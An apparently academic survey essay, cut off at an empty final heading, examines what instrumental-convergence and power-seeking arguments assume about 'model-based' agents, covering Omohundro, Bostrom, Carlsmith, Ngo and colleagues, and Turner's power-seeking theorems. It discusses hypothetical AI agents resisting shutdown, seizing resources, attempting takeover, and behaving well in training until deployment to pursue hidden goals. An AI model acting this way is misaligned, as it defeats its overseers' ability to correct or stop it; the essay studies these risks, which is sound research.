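# What instrumental-convergence and power-seeking arguments need from a "model-based" agent

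## What do the arguments claim, and what can "model-based" mean?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, help with a wide range of final goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake. Suppose an engineer builds a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. The machine can't count sand once someone switches it off, so staying on helps it reach its goal, even though the goal doesn't mention survival. Much the same is true of a machine that computes digits of pi or one that fetches coffee. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue from such examples that capable AI agents will tend to resist shutdown and seek power (the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's current situation), and that a sufficiently capable agent might permanently take control away from humanity.

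Something in the agent has to lead it to take the actions that would help it reach its goals. In the usual picture, the agent uses a model of the world to predict where each course of action leads, then picks the best. Many trained systems do not obviously work this way. How far the argument applies to today's language-model agents (language models run in a loop with tools and memory to carry out multi-step tasks) depends partly on what sort of "model-based" agent it requires.

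### Incentive, behaviour, catastrophe

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls the sentence apart at that word and then adds a stronger claim, which any argument for existential catastrophe also needs. In plainer terms than Thorstad's, the claims are these:

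- The incentive claim: power or survival would help the agent reach its goal. Thorstad calls this goal realization.
- The behaviour claim: the agent will in fact act to gain power or to avoid shutdown. This is Thorstad's goal pursuit.
- The catastrophe claim: the agent will do so to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's term is catastrophic goal pursuit.

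An agent can have an incentive and never act on it. Thorstad illustrates this with money, which would help with many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money some of the time, but few do so in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity.

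The gap has another cause besides scruples. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, but also proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. When two options are unranked, convergence does not predict which one the agent will take. According to the paper, the predictions should be better for agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

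Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, find the gap less troubling. They argue that a misaligned agent far superior to humans would gain a great deal from disempowering humanity and lose little. That seems right if the agent's goals give no weight to what happens to people. If they do, how easily it could disempower humanity is irrelevant, as in the bank example. Misalignment also comes in degrees. In Thorstad's example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat. He doubts that either the informal arguments or the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish the catastrophe claim.

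### The textbook distinction

The phrase "model-based" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ while the world is in state $s$. It receives a reward $r$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps observations to actions. Training aims at a policy that collects as much total reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Real agents seldom see the whole state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lets the policy depend on the full history of observations and actions.

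A world model, in this setting, is information from which one can predict the consequences of actions, such as the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based learning as a process in two stages. The algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from data, and then runs a planning method on the estimated model to compute a good policy. Model-free learning skips the estimate and learns values or policies directly. The best-known example, Q-learning, keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: the total reward to expect after taking that action and acting well from then on. After every step it moves the number a little towards what just happened:

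$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork where the left corridor leads to a room with a parcel worth 4 points and the right corridor to a room with a parcel worth 3. After enough practice, a Q-learning robot has stored values of 4 for turning left and 3 for turning right, so it goes left. A model-based robot has a map and a list of each room's reward, calculates the same values, and also goes left. Someone then carries both robots into the left room, where they find that the parcel is now worth only 1. Back at the fork, the model-based robot recalculates and turns right, but the Q-learning robot still has a value of 4 stored for turning left. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting, it needs four more trips to the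 left room before that value falls below 3, even if its estimate for the room has already dropped to 1.

The two kinds of algorithm also differ in what they have to store. *Statistical Foundations* counts an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model would take. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has 4 million entries and a Q-table has 4,000. A table that small cannot hold a full model of an arbitrary environment, but a large neural network may have room for both a policy and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

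### The training algorithm and the trained computation

So far "model-based" has described a way of learning, but some authors use it for a way of deciding. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) defines model-based reinforcement learning as using a model of the world to simulate the consequences of different actions at decision time. Some systems are model-based in both senses. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns a model during training and consults it before every move with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and picks the action with the best predicted long-run result. A system can also be model-based in only one sense, either in how it learns or in how it decides.

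DreamerV2, the Atari-playing system of *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), is model-based in its training. One network learns to predict how the game unfolds. With that network held fixed, a policy network (the "actor") and a network that estimates future reward (the "critic") learn entirely from simulated play. This is attractive because the policy can improve without a fresh query to the real environment for every update, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When DreamerV2 plays the actual game, the actor chooses a move from the world model's encoding of the current state, without first simulating any futures.

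The opposite case, in which model-free training produces an agent that appears to plan, is more surprising. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network trained this way on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, here four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid, and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no separate world model or search routine, only three rounds of internal computation before each move. Very simple classifiers that read the network's activity at a single square could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than classifiers that saw only the raw board. The decoded plans formed over the rounds of computation, and the agent sometimes dropped a promising route that turned out to be blocked. Altering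 the plan inside the network could steer what the agent did. The learned procedure looked like a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

This is one agent and one puzzle, and the network's internal layout matches the grid square by square, which probably helps. The result shows that model-free training can produce a planner, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. It supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's general point that "model-free" describes how a policy changes during training and leaves open what processes produce the behaviour afterwards. The power-seeking arguments depend on the trained computation, because that determines whether the agent resists shutdown, and the training label is only weak evidence about that computation.

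### Three readings

If the arguments need a "model-based" agent, they could need any of the following.

- The explicit-search reading: the arguments apply only to agents that, when they act, generate candidate plans, predict their results with a world model and choose by those results. MuZero is the clear case. The Sokoban agent seems to qualify too, even though nobody wrote its search.
- The predictive-knowledge reading: the arguments apply to any agent whose choices draw on learned knowledge of what its actions lead to, whatever form that knowledge takes. DreamerV2's actor fits, since it acts on a representation that another network learned for the sake of prediction.
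- The outcome-optimization reading: the arguments apply to any agent that reliably brings about high-scoring outcomes, however it does so. A lookup table that lists a perfect tic-tac-toe move for every position would count.

Search needs a model, because without predictions there is nothing to compare, but an agent can have a model without searching it, as DreamerV2 shows. An agent might also be competent without either. A commenter on the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) gives the example of an agent that solves simple mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. It gets out every time, yet it is hard to find a model in it. Another commenter replies that an agent which *learned* the rule would presumably have inferred it from a model of what mazes are. That may be true, but trial and error could also reinforce the habit directly.

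The readings do not quite form a sequence in which each includes every agent covered by the one before. A planner with a badly wrong world model still searches but fails, so it satisfies the explicit-search reading but not the outcome-optimization one. Q-tables are also hard to classify. Each entry is a kind of prediction, but only of total reward, and does not record which state comes next. Under the definition of a world model used here, a bare Q-table does not contain one, so it belongs with the competent agents that may lack predictive knowledge, though a broader definition would change that classification.

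Definitions of "world model" tend to be broad. Zhu remarks that the term is surprisingly ambiguous, and that even an ordinary policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every policy counts, the predictive-knowledge reading excludes nothing. A more useful reading requires knowledge of what follows from *actions*. A network trained to predict the next frame of a video, with no information about what anyone did, has learned regularities, but an agent couldn't use it to predict what would follow from turning left instead of right. Zhu suggests that language models may learn the effects of actions from text, which contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened as a result.

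This matters mainly when agents meet situations they have not practised. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares the tic-tac-toe lookup table with a program that chooses moves by searching the game tree. The two play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Shah's criterion for goal-directedness is whether one can predict an agent's behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve some goal. He does not use search as the criterion, because many humans are goal-directed with no explicit goal in the brain to search by, and a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter "A" is hardly pursuing a goal. The familiar warning that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead is a prediction of this kind, about how an agent will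 respond to an attempt to switch it off, perhaps for the first time.

The answer may also differ from claim to claim. The incentive claim assumes almost nothing about the agent's internals. A lookup table wins more games if nobody unplugs the computer, and this fact about the task holds whether or not anything in the machine represents it. The behaviour claim requires that the fact somehow affect what the agent does. Search is one way this can happen. Another might be training in which shutdowns happened and reduced reward, so that the policy gradually came to avoid them without any foresight at the moment of action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that even an agent running on learned rules of thumb could seek power dangerously, because training selects those rules for their usefulness.

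The catastrophe claim is harder to support that way. No training process can let an agent disempower humanity a few thousand times and reward it for doing so, so the agent would have to predict that disempowering humanity would work, or extend habits it had learned on much smaller things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow that agents built out of context-bound heuristics may be less drawn to the extreme forms of power-seeking than general planners are, though they say this hypothesis has yet to be tested in complex environments.

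## What do the informal arguments assume the agent can do?

The best-known early argument is about a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) asks what the robot would do if someone tried to unplug it. Like the sand-counting machine, the robot can't pursue its goal once it is off, so Omohundro concludes that it will act to prevent this. By the same reasoning, he argues, it will break into other computers, copy itself and take resources, because all of these lead to more or better chess. He calls such tendencies drives. The robot needs abilities beyond playing chess well, and later writers specify them more explicitly than Omohundro does.

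### Drives in any goal-seeking system

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He thinks the same pressures act on all such systems, whether engineers build them from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His argument needs "most likely" to mean most likely by the system's own estimate rather than most likely in fact, even though his definition sounds like the outcome-optimization reading, on which only competence matters. When he explains why a system would take care over its goals before rewriting its own software, he adds that it must have "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions".

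He also argues that sufficiently powerful systems will converge on one architecture, whatever they started with. They will have an explicit utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability, and they will choose the action with the highest expected utility. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. If it prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles and use up its fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards. Evolution and markets tend to remove such inconsistencies, but only when some competitor is already exploiting them. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

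On this account, a system can start out as less than a fully rational planner, as long as it has enough foresight to see that rewriting itself would be beneficial. Without that foresight, only outside pressure from rivals and selection would push it to become more rational.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a later post on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, extends the drives to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. Bacteria are an odd addition because nothing inside a bacterium has to predict anything. It does things that keep it alive because ancestors that did them left more descendants. The word "drive" therefore covers two different mechanisms. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, calls the bacterial kind pseudoconsequentialist, meaning that the system behaves in some ways as if it chose actions for their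 results but makes no forecasts. Another of its examples is a program that learns the video game Pong by repeating whatever won last time.

The two mechanisms behave differently when the environment changes. Arbital notes that natural selection did not immediately adjust when humans started using birth control. The Pong program has the same limitation, because its habits work only while the game stays roughly the same. Arbital holds that reasoning about convergent strategies relies on "at least pseudoconsequentialism". That requirement seems right for dangers that the system, or whatever shaped it, has met many times, but it seems too weak for the chess robot, which is supposed to block the very first attempt to unplug it.

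The sentence in the 2016 post's title is roughly that if your goal is to play good chess and better algorithms would help, you *should* try to improve your algorithms. This also has a gap, because it phrases the incentive claim as advice, and a system that cannot tell that better algorithms would help cannot follow that advice.

### Agents that recognise their reasons

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts what "intelligent agents" will pursue, and its assumptions about their abilities come from his definition of intelligence, which is something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Other things equal, an agent with more of this skill is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals and to act accordingly. He therefore concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence, since a weaker agent might have a good reason to stay switched on without recognising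 it.

He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes overcomes. His counterexample is that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but many people file one because it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. The example fits his account well, since a person who had never heard of the penalties would have the same reason to file but would probably not do it.

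Bostrom's convergence argument needs an agent that knows what its actions lead to and lets this knowledge guide its choices, which is the predictive-knowledge reading. The agent doesn't have to search, though it is natural to picture one that does, since Bostrom writes of intelligent search for the best plans and includes planning in his definition of intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper he allows for a powerful "optimization process" with nothing in it that resembles beliefs or desires, but there he is defending a separate thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Such an optimizer might still have instrumental reasons, but Bostrom's explanation of why agents act on them would need restating before it applied.

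Knowledge can also make an agent *less* inclined to keep itself running. Bostrom points out that for a software agent, which can copy itself, the survival of one copy may matter little, while keeping its goals unchanged matters a great deal. An agent that understood this might let an engineer switch off one copy and put all its effort into preventing changes to its goals. A system that had merely learned to avoid shutdown would presumably avoid it whether or not it had other copies. So the choice of reading can affect what we should expect an agent to do, as well as which agents the argument covers.

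### Carlsmith's test for planning

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is far more explicit about what the agent must be able to do. He restricts his argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or military strategy, and they have what he calls agentic planning and strategic awareness. His test for agentic planning has two parts:

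1. The system uses a model of the world that represents how its actions cause outcomes.
2. It selects actions that lead to outcomes which rate highly by its criteria.

Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. People dispute whether human brains really work in this two-part way, but Carlsmith requires only that a system come close enough to justify predicting its behaviour as if it did. The system can use any algorithm and represent things in any form. Its objectives need not be written down as a function, and its planner may consist of many parts that do not plan individually. In one of his examples, three programs together plan for a company: one drafts business plans, another predicts each plan's earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find it legal and ethical.

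MuZero, a game-playing program that searches a learned model before each move, passes the test, as does the earlier Go program AlphaGo, while thermostats and forest fires fail. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith cannot tell whether it does anything close enough to representing long-term consequences and acting in light of them. So impressive behaviour over a long game isn't enough for him, though it would be on the outcome-optimization reading. He is similarly cautious about systems like GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict human-written text. It might do something like planning as it produces its output, and the output alone might not reveal this. If it only writes an excellent business plan on request, without choosing its words to promote some objective, it does not qualify.

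Strategic awareness concerns what the model covers. Roughly, the system should be able to predict, for example, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. It should do this about as well as a human could, and use the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game of Go. It clearly uses explicit search, but it poses no threat of the kind at issue. In Carlsmith's argument, then, the breadth of the world model matters at least as much as whether the system searches it.

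Carlsmith expects a system with both properties to seek power by default if it plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, since it can recognise that power would help. He treats this as an empirical generalization that may have exceptions. For example, training might produce a system that runs an electricity grid and schemes to supply only town A, but never considers a plan that involves taking control of anything else. Carlsmith calls this a "delicate dance", because the system would have to know enough to see the advantages of power and yet consistently pass over them.

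The "close enough" standard has a weakness, which Carlsmith partly acknowledges. He needs to predict that a system will seek power whenever it is planning for bad objectives, power would promote them, and its models represent this. He has tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions. That makes them nearly true by definition, but leaves it uncertain whether a given system fits the definitions. Behaving like a planner on familiar work isn't enough to show that it does. A coding agent might be predictable as a planner while it fixes bugs but not when someone tries to shut it down. Carlsmith lists this part of the argument among his top candidates for where the abstractions might mislead, and warns against sliding between weaker and stronger notions of planning.

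In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version that doesn't require planning. If a system promotes outcomes of a certain type across a wide range of complex circumstances, we should expect it to do the same in a further circumstance where seeking power would promote those outcomes, and so we should expect it to seek power there. This is an argument for the outcome-optimization reading, and it depends almost entirely on the expectation that the behaviour will generalize. If developers trained the system to get results without any power-seeking they could observe, the restraint might generalize too. Carlsmith grants that the case then looks weaker, and he thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on something like planning.

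Carlsmith's own example of machines discovering the value of resources is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, though they were not directly rewarded for doing so. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents. The result shows that resource-taking can emerge from training. But the agents learned it in a game where controlling the blocks affected their reward, so the result gives little indication of what they would do in a situation they had never practised.

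### Whether the 2025 conditions ask for more

In an essay from 2025, Carlsmith returns to what an AI needs in order to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic ways that its designers did not intend. Four of his conditions concern agency:

- The AI can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria, and execute them.
- Planning of this kind drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
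- Its later behaviour is coherent enough that it carries out the plan instead of abandoning it.
- Its search includes a plan that involves going rogue.

The second condition distinguishes having an ability from using it. Carlsmith says a language model may be able to write a decent business plan without choosing its text by predicting the text's effects and comparing them with the effects of alternatives. People can also plan, but often act without planning.

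Carlsmith's new list is stricter than the 2021 report mainly because it requires the agent to be planning the particular action, with the rogue option among those it considers, and not just to be a planner in general. Most of the list's content is older. The 2021 report already excluded systems that write plans without acting on them, and the grid example already allowed for a planner that never considers seeking power. Carlsmith judges that existing AI agents already meet the first three conditions, at least in weak forms, which suggests that by "searching over plans" he does not mean a search routine like MuZero's. A reader who took the phrase literally would adopt the explicit-search reading and apply a stricter test than the 2021 one, especially as the list does not repeat the "close enough" clause. Carlsmith also presents the conditions as a description of the most paradigmatic kind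 of rogue behaviour, which leaves room for other kinds.

An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, counts an AI as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it do so. By this definition, an AI that acted only from habit and ended up in control of everything would never have tried to take over. The post allows that one could relax the assumption that the AI predicts, and people living under such an AI would have little reason to care whether it gained control through prediction or habit.

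The 2025 essay does require more of the agent when it discusses incentives. Carlsmith thinks his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague, because an agent's motives and options have to favour power on balance, and it isn't enough that some part of its motivation does. He describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company with a 50-50 chance of success. Even if she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and she will have to go on the run. If she fails, the police may catch her. Whether she tries depends on how she weighs all this against keeping her job.

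Besides predicting that power is useful, an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover would have to estimate its chances of success, what the attempt would involve, and how well things would go if it just did its work. Most of these estimates are unnecessary if takeover is easy and can be achieved in many ways, the case the classic arguments focused on. Those arguments didn't need a detailed account of how the agent weighs its options because they assumed it had overwhelming ability.

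### Model-free training, predictive agents

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) suppose that developers train a large network to predict its data, then fine-tune it with model-free reinforcement learning on human feedback. They still argue that a sufficiently capable system trained this way would probably seek power, and they expect much the same analysis to hold for model-based training.

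They can do this because their argument depends on what the trained network computes. In their terms, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes its behaviour could influence, represents predictions about which high-level actions would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes.

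In another version of the paper, Ngo and colleagues illustrate the explicit case with PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current state, how states change, and reward. Before acting, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines its plan accordingly. They add that a single model-free network could also plan if it had learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. The three conditions don't require the network to generate alternatives and go through them one at a time. They match the predictive-knowledge reading, but also require the predictions to consistently determine what the agent does.

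They say it is an important open question how far existing policies meet the conditions. One piece of evidence is a neuron that researchers found in an agent trained to play Capture the Flag in a first-person shooter. The neuron activates when an opponent takes the agent's flag. This supports only the first condition, because an agent can register the loss of its flag without predicting which of its actions would prevent it. The Sokoban network described earlier is better evidence, because altering its internal plan could change its actions.

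Ngo and colleagues rely more on a forecast that developers will choose architectures that can support planning, and that training will push networks to develop it, because planning uses limited data efficiently and helps with long tasks. The forecast is reasonable, but it means that the argument from model-free training to power-seeking depends on the agent having learned to predict.

The agent also needs goals with a broad scope. An agent that wants one cup of coffee has reason to survive only until it gets the coffee. An agent with a goal that extends over years has reason to care about what happens after training, and this part of the paper's argument requires the most foresight. Suppose the agent has a long-term goal that its developers would not want. If it can work out that it is in training, it can predict that high reward now will make people more willing to deploy it and training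 less likely to change its goal. So it behaves well until it detects that training is over. A short-sighted agent with the same unwanted goal would pursue it immediately, and training would correct it.

### Taking the abilities away

The chess robot might know what unplugging does, and use that knowledge in its choices, without ever generating and comparing candidate plans. Bostrom's argument would still mostly apply, because the robot can recognise a reason to stay on. The robot would pass Carlsmith's 2021 test as long as people can predict what it does from what it knows and what would win more games. It would also meet Ngo and colleagues' conditions, provided that it still chooses actions based on its predictions. Carlsmith's 2025 list, taken literally, would no longer cover the robot, because it does no search in which a rogue plan could appear.

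Omohundro's argument about self-protection could still apply to a robot that never compares alternatives, because blocking a hand is a simple response to a danger the robot understands. Self-improvement is harder to imagine in such a robot. Most ways of rewriting a chess program would break it, so the robot would need remarkable luck, or a great deal of relevant training, to find a good one. The same is true of any long and unfamiliar plan, including one to take power from humanity.

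The arguments weaken much further if the robot also loses its predictive knowledge and keeps only its skill, so that it repeats whatever kinds of move have won before. Unplugging it would still end its chess, so the incentive claim still holds. But the robot can no longer recognise the danger, so Bostrom's step from incentive to behaviour fails. Carlsmith's main argument fails too, leaving the one in his footnote. The robot also can't carry out the deception that Ngo and colleagues describe, because that requires an agent to connect its conduct in training with what will happen afterwards. Training might still have given the robot a habit of avoiding shutdown, but that possibility needs separate evidence.

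Alternatively, the robot might come to value resources for their own sake. Many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training might reinforce their acquisition until it becomes a goal. Ngo and colleagues report a similar case from a small experiment. Researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which took one key, in an environment with more boxes than keys. When they tested it with more keys than boxes, it still competently collected keys, most of which it could not use.

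Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks it changes the structure of the traditional argument. The case would depend on specific hypotheses about which motives training instils, rather than on power being useful for a wide range of goals. Instrumental convergence might still explain why training rewarded gathering resources, but the agent would not need to understand what the resources were for.

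## What do the power-seeking theorems assume about how an agent chooses?

The informal arguments rely on what an agent understands to connect its incentives to its behaviour. Several theorems instead count, over many possible goals, how often pursuing the goal well involves staying switched on or keeping options open. These theorems seem to require very little of the agent, so they might support the outcome-optimization reading, on which only reliable success matters.

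### Power as an average

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with a simplified world called a Markov decision process. It has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from state $s$. If this total is high for many different reward functions, $s$ is a good place to be almost whatever the goal, so they define power as an average:

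$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns a total into an amount per step, which keeps power finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1, when distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

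Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, and the average reward there is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states is better has power 2/3, the expected maximum of two such numbers. An agent with three states to choose from has power 3/4.

An action seeks power if it leads to more powerful states than the alternative does, but it isn't necessarily the best action. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the move to the less powerful state is optimal twice as often. For most reward functions, the more powerful state is a detour. Turner and colleagues therefore need a separate proof about what optimal agents tend to do.

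### Why shutdown tends to lose

In a simple example, an agent can choose "off", which leads to a single final state, or "on", which leads to a junction with three other final states to choose from. Once the agent reaches a final state, it stays there. Only its long-run average reward counts, so rewards along the way don't matter. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by choosing "on".

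Another way to reach the 18 is closer to the actual proof. In each of the six arrangements where off is best, swapping the off state's reward with that of any of the three on states makes staying on best. No two of these swaps produce the same result, so six arrangements with three swaps each give 18. Turner and colleagues prove that such swaps are available whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that one could relabel the states so that the smaller set fits inside the larger.

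Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by comparing reward functions that differ only in how their values are assigned to states. Shuffling one function's values among the states in every possible way produces a family of reward functions. In every such family, at least as many members favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. This claim is not about the reward functions that engineers are likely to write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of a family may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power.

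Shutdown is best in only six of the 24 arrangements, but so is each of the three on states, so the count doesn't make shutdown especially unattractive. The general result is that an agent maximizing its average reward tends not to end up in *any* particular state where it could stay forever. A robot, for example, tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but it may well pass through. Shutdown, however, has no exit, so an agent that will end up elsewhere has to avoid it completely.

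The agent also has to be far-sighted. If it cared only about the next reward, it would compare the off state with the junction, and shuffling the rewards makes each the better option equally often. The advantage of staying on comes from the states the agent can reach after the junction.

### What optimality leaves open

An optimal policy assigns a best action to every state. The theorem doesn't depend on how the policy was produced. A program that searches through possible futures, a Q-learning agent that has finished learning, and a lookup table copied from either would all stay on in the same 18 arrangements. So the theorem doesn't require explicit search, and it seems not to require predictive knowledge either.

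But optimality is a very strong assumption. An optimal agent makes the best choice even in states it has never visited, such as when somebody first reaches for the off switch. A table can contain the right action for that state because a planner filled it in beforehand, or by luck. The theorem assumes that the right action is there. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that the agent cannot observe the full state in most real tasks, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

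The appendix to "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows how much an agent's knowledge can matter. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. The appendix also describes an environment with an astronomical number of actions. If the agent goes left, it can easily reach either of two final states. If it goes right, it can reach any of three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and every other action leads to the third. Going right gives more power by the paper's formula, but an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so in practice it has more power on the left.

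Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. With rewards again uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 when it knows nothing, 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 when it knows everything. On this measure, which option gives the agent more power can reverse as the agent learns. The first measure alone may therefore not predict how a real agent behaves, because it doesn't account for what the agent knows.

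### Decision rules that can change target

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable setting $\theta$, such as a utility function, and write $p(B \mid \theta)$ for the probability that the rule picks an outcome from the set $B$. Suppose that every setting which favours $A$ over $B$ has $n$ shuffled versions which favour $B$ over $A$, with no version counted twice. The rule is then retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways, and the following holds for every family of shuffled settings:

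$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') < p(A\mid\theta')\}$$

In the on/off example, $A$ contains the off state, $B$ contains the three on states, and $n$ is 3. For an agent that picks the best outcome, the inequality is 18 ≥ 3 × 6.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for a varied list of rules. The table shows how several of them choose under the 24 arrangements of the rewards 1 to 4. A rule "favours on" in an arrangement if it is more likely to pick one of the on states than the off state.

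| How the rule picks a final state | Favours on | Favours off | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| The worst one | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| At random, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| At random among those with reward 3 or more | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| The better of two random draws | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Completely at random | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the off state | 0 | 24 | 0 |

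All but the last row satisfy the inequality. An agent that reliably brings about the worst outcome by its own standards "tends to seek power" as much as one that brings about the best, and an agent that ignores its goals does so even more consistently. These are odd cases of power-seeking. The minimizer has no use for power in any ordinary sense, and stays on only because staying on leads to three of the four possible outcomes.

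Each rule in the table implicitly assumes that the agent can bring about whichever final *outcome* it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. An agent that chose between the on and off buttons at random would shut itself down half the time, instead of a quarter of the time as in the table.

They make the same point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has five actions. If every action except "down" is fatal at the starting position, and a rule can be retargeted only among immediate actions, then most of the rule's settings pick a fatal action, and the theorem predicts that the agent will tend to die. It predicts survival only for rules that can be retargeted among later consequences. So the theorem requires the agent's choices to be connected to later consequences, but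 it doesn't specify what makes the connection.

For learned agents, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the whole training process, which turns a reward function into a policy. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rearranging the rewards can't make it go anywhere else. Go-Explore, which explores far more thoroughly, probably can be redirected to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful training method can produce agents for many different tasks.

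This is compatible with a trained policy made entirely of habits, as long as training included the relevant outcomes. But if the agent has never been near an off switch, changing the rewards for what happens afterwards can't have shaped its habits there. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that reward modifies a network during training and doesn't necessarily become what the network pursues. Their account of advanced agents relies on the speculation that a highly capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, using its model of the environment, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. On this interpretation, the theorem applies to the agent's internal planning, and it hardly matters whether its policy is optimal for the training reward function.

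The rule in the last row of the table always picks "off", so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that accepted shutdown regardless of its other goals would be following a rule of this kind, even if it pursued those goals skilfully the rest of the time.

### Goals that training leaves open

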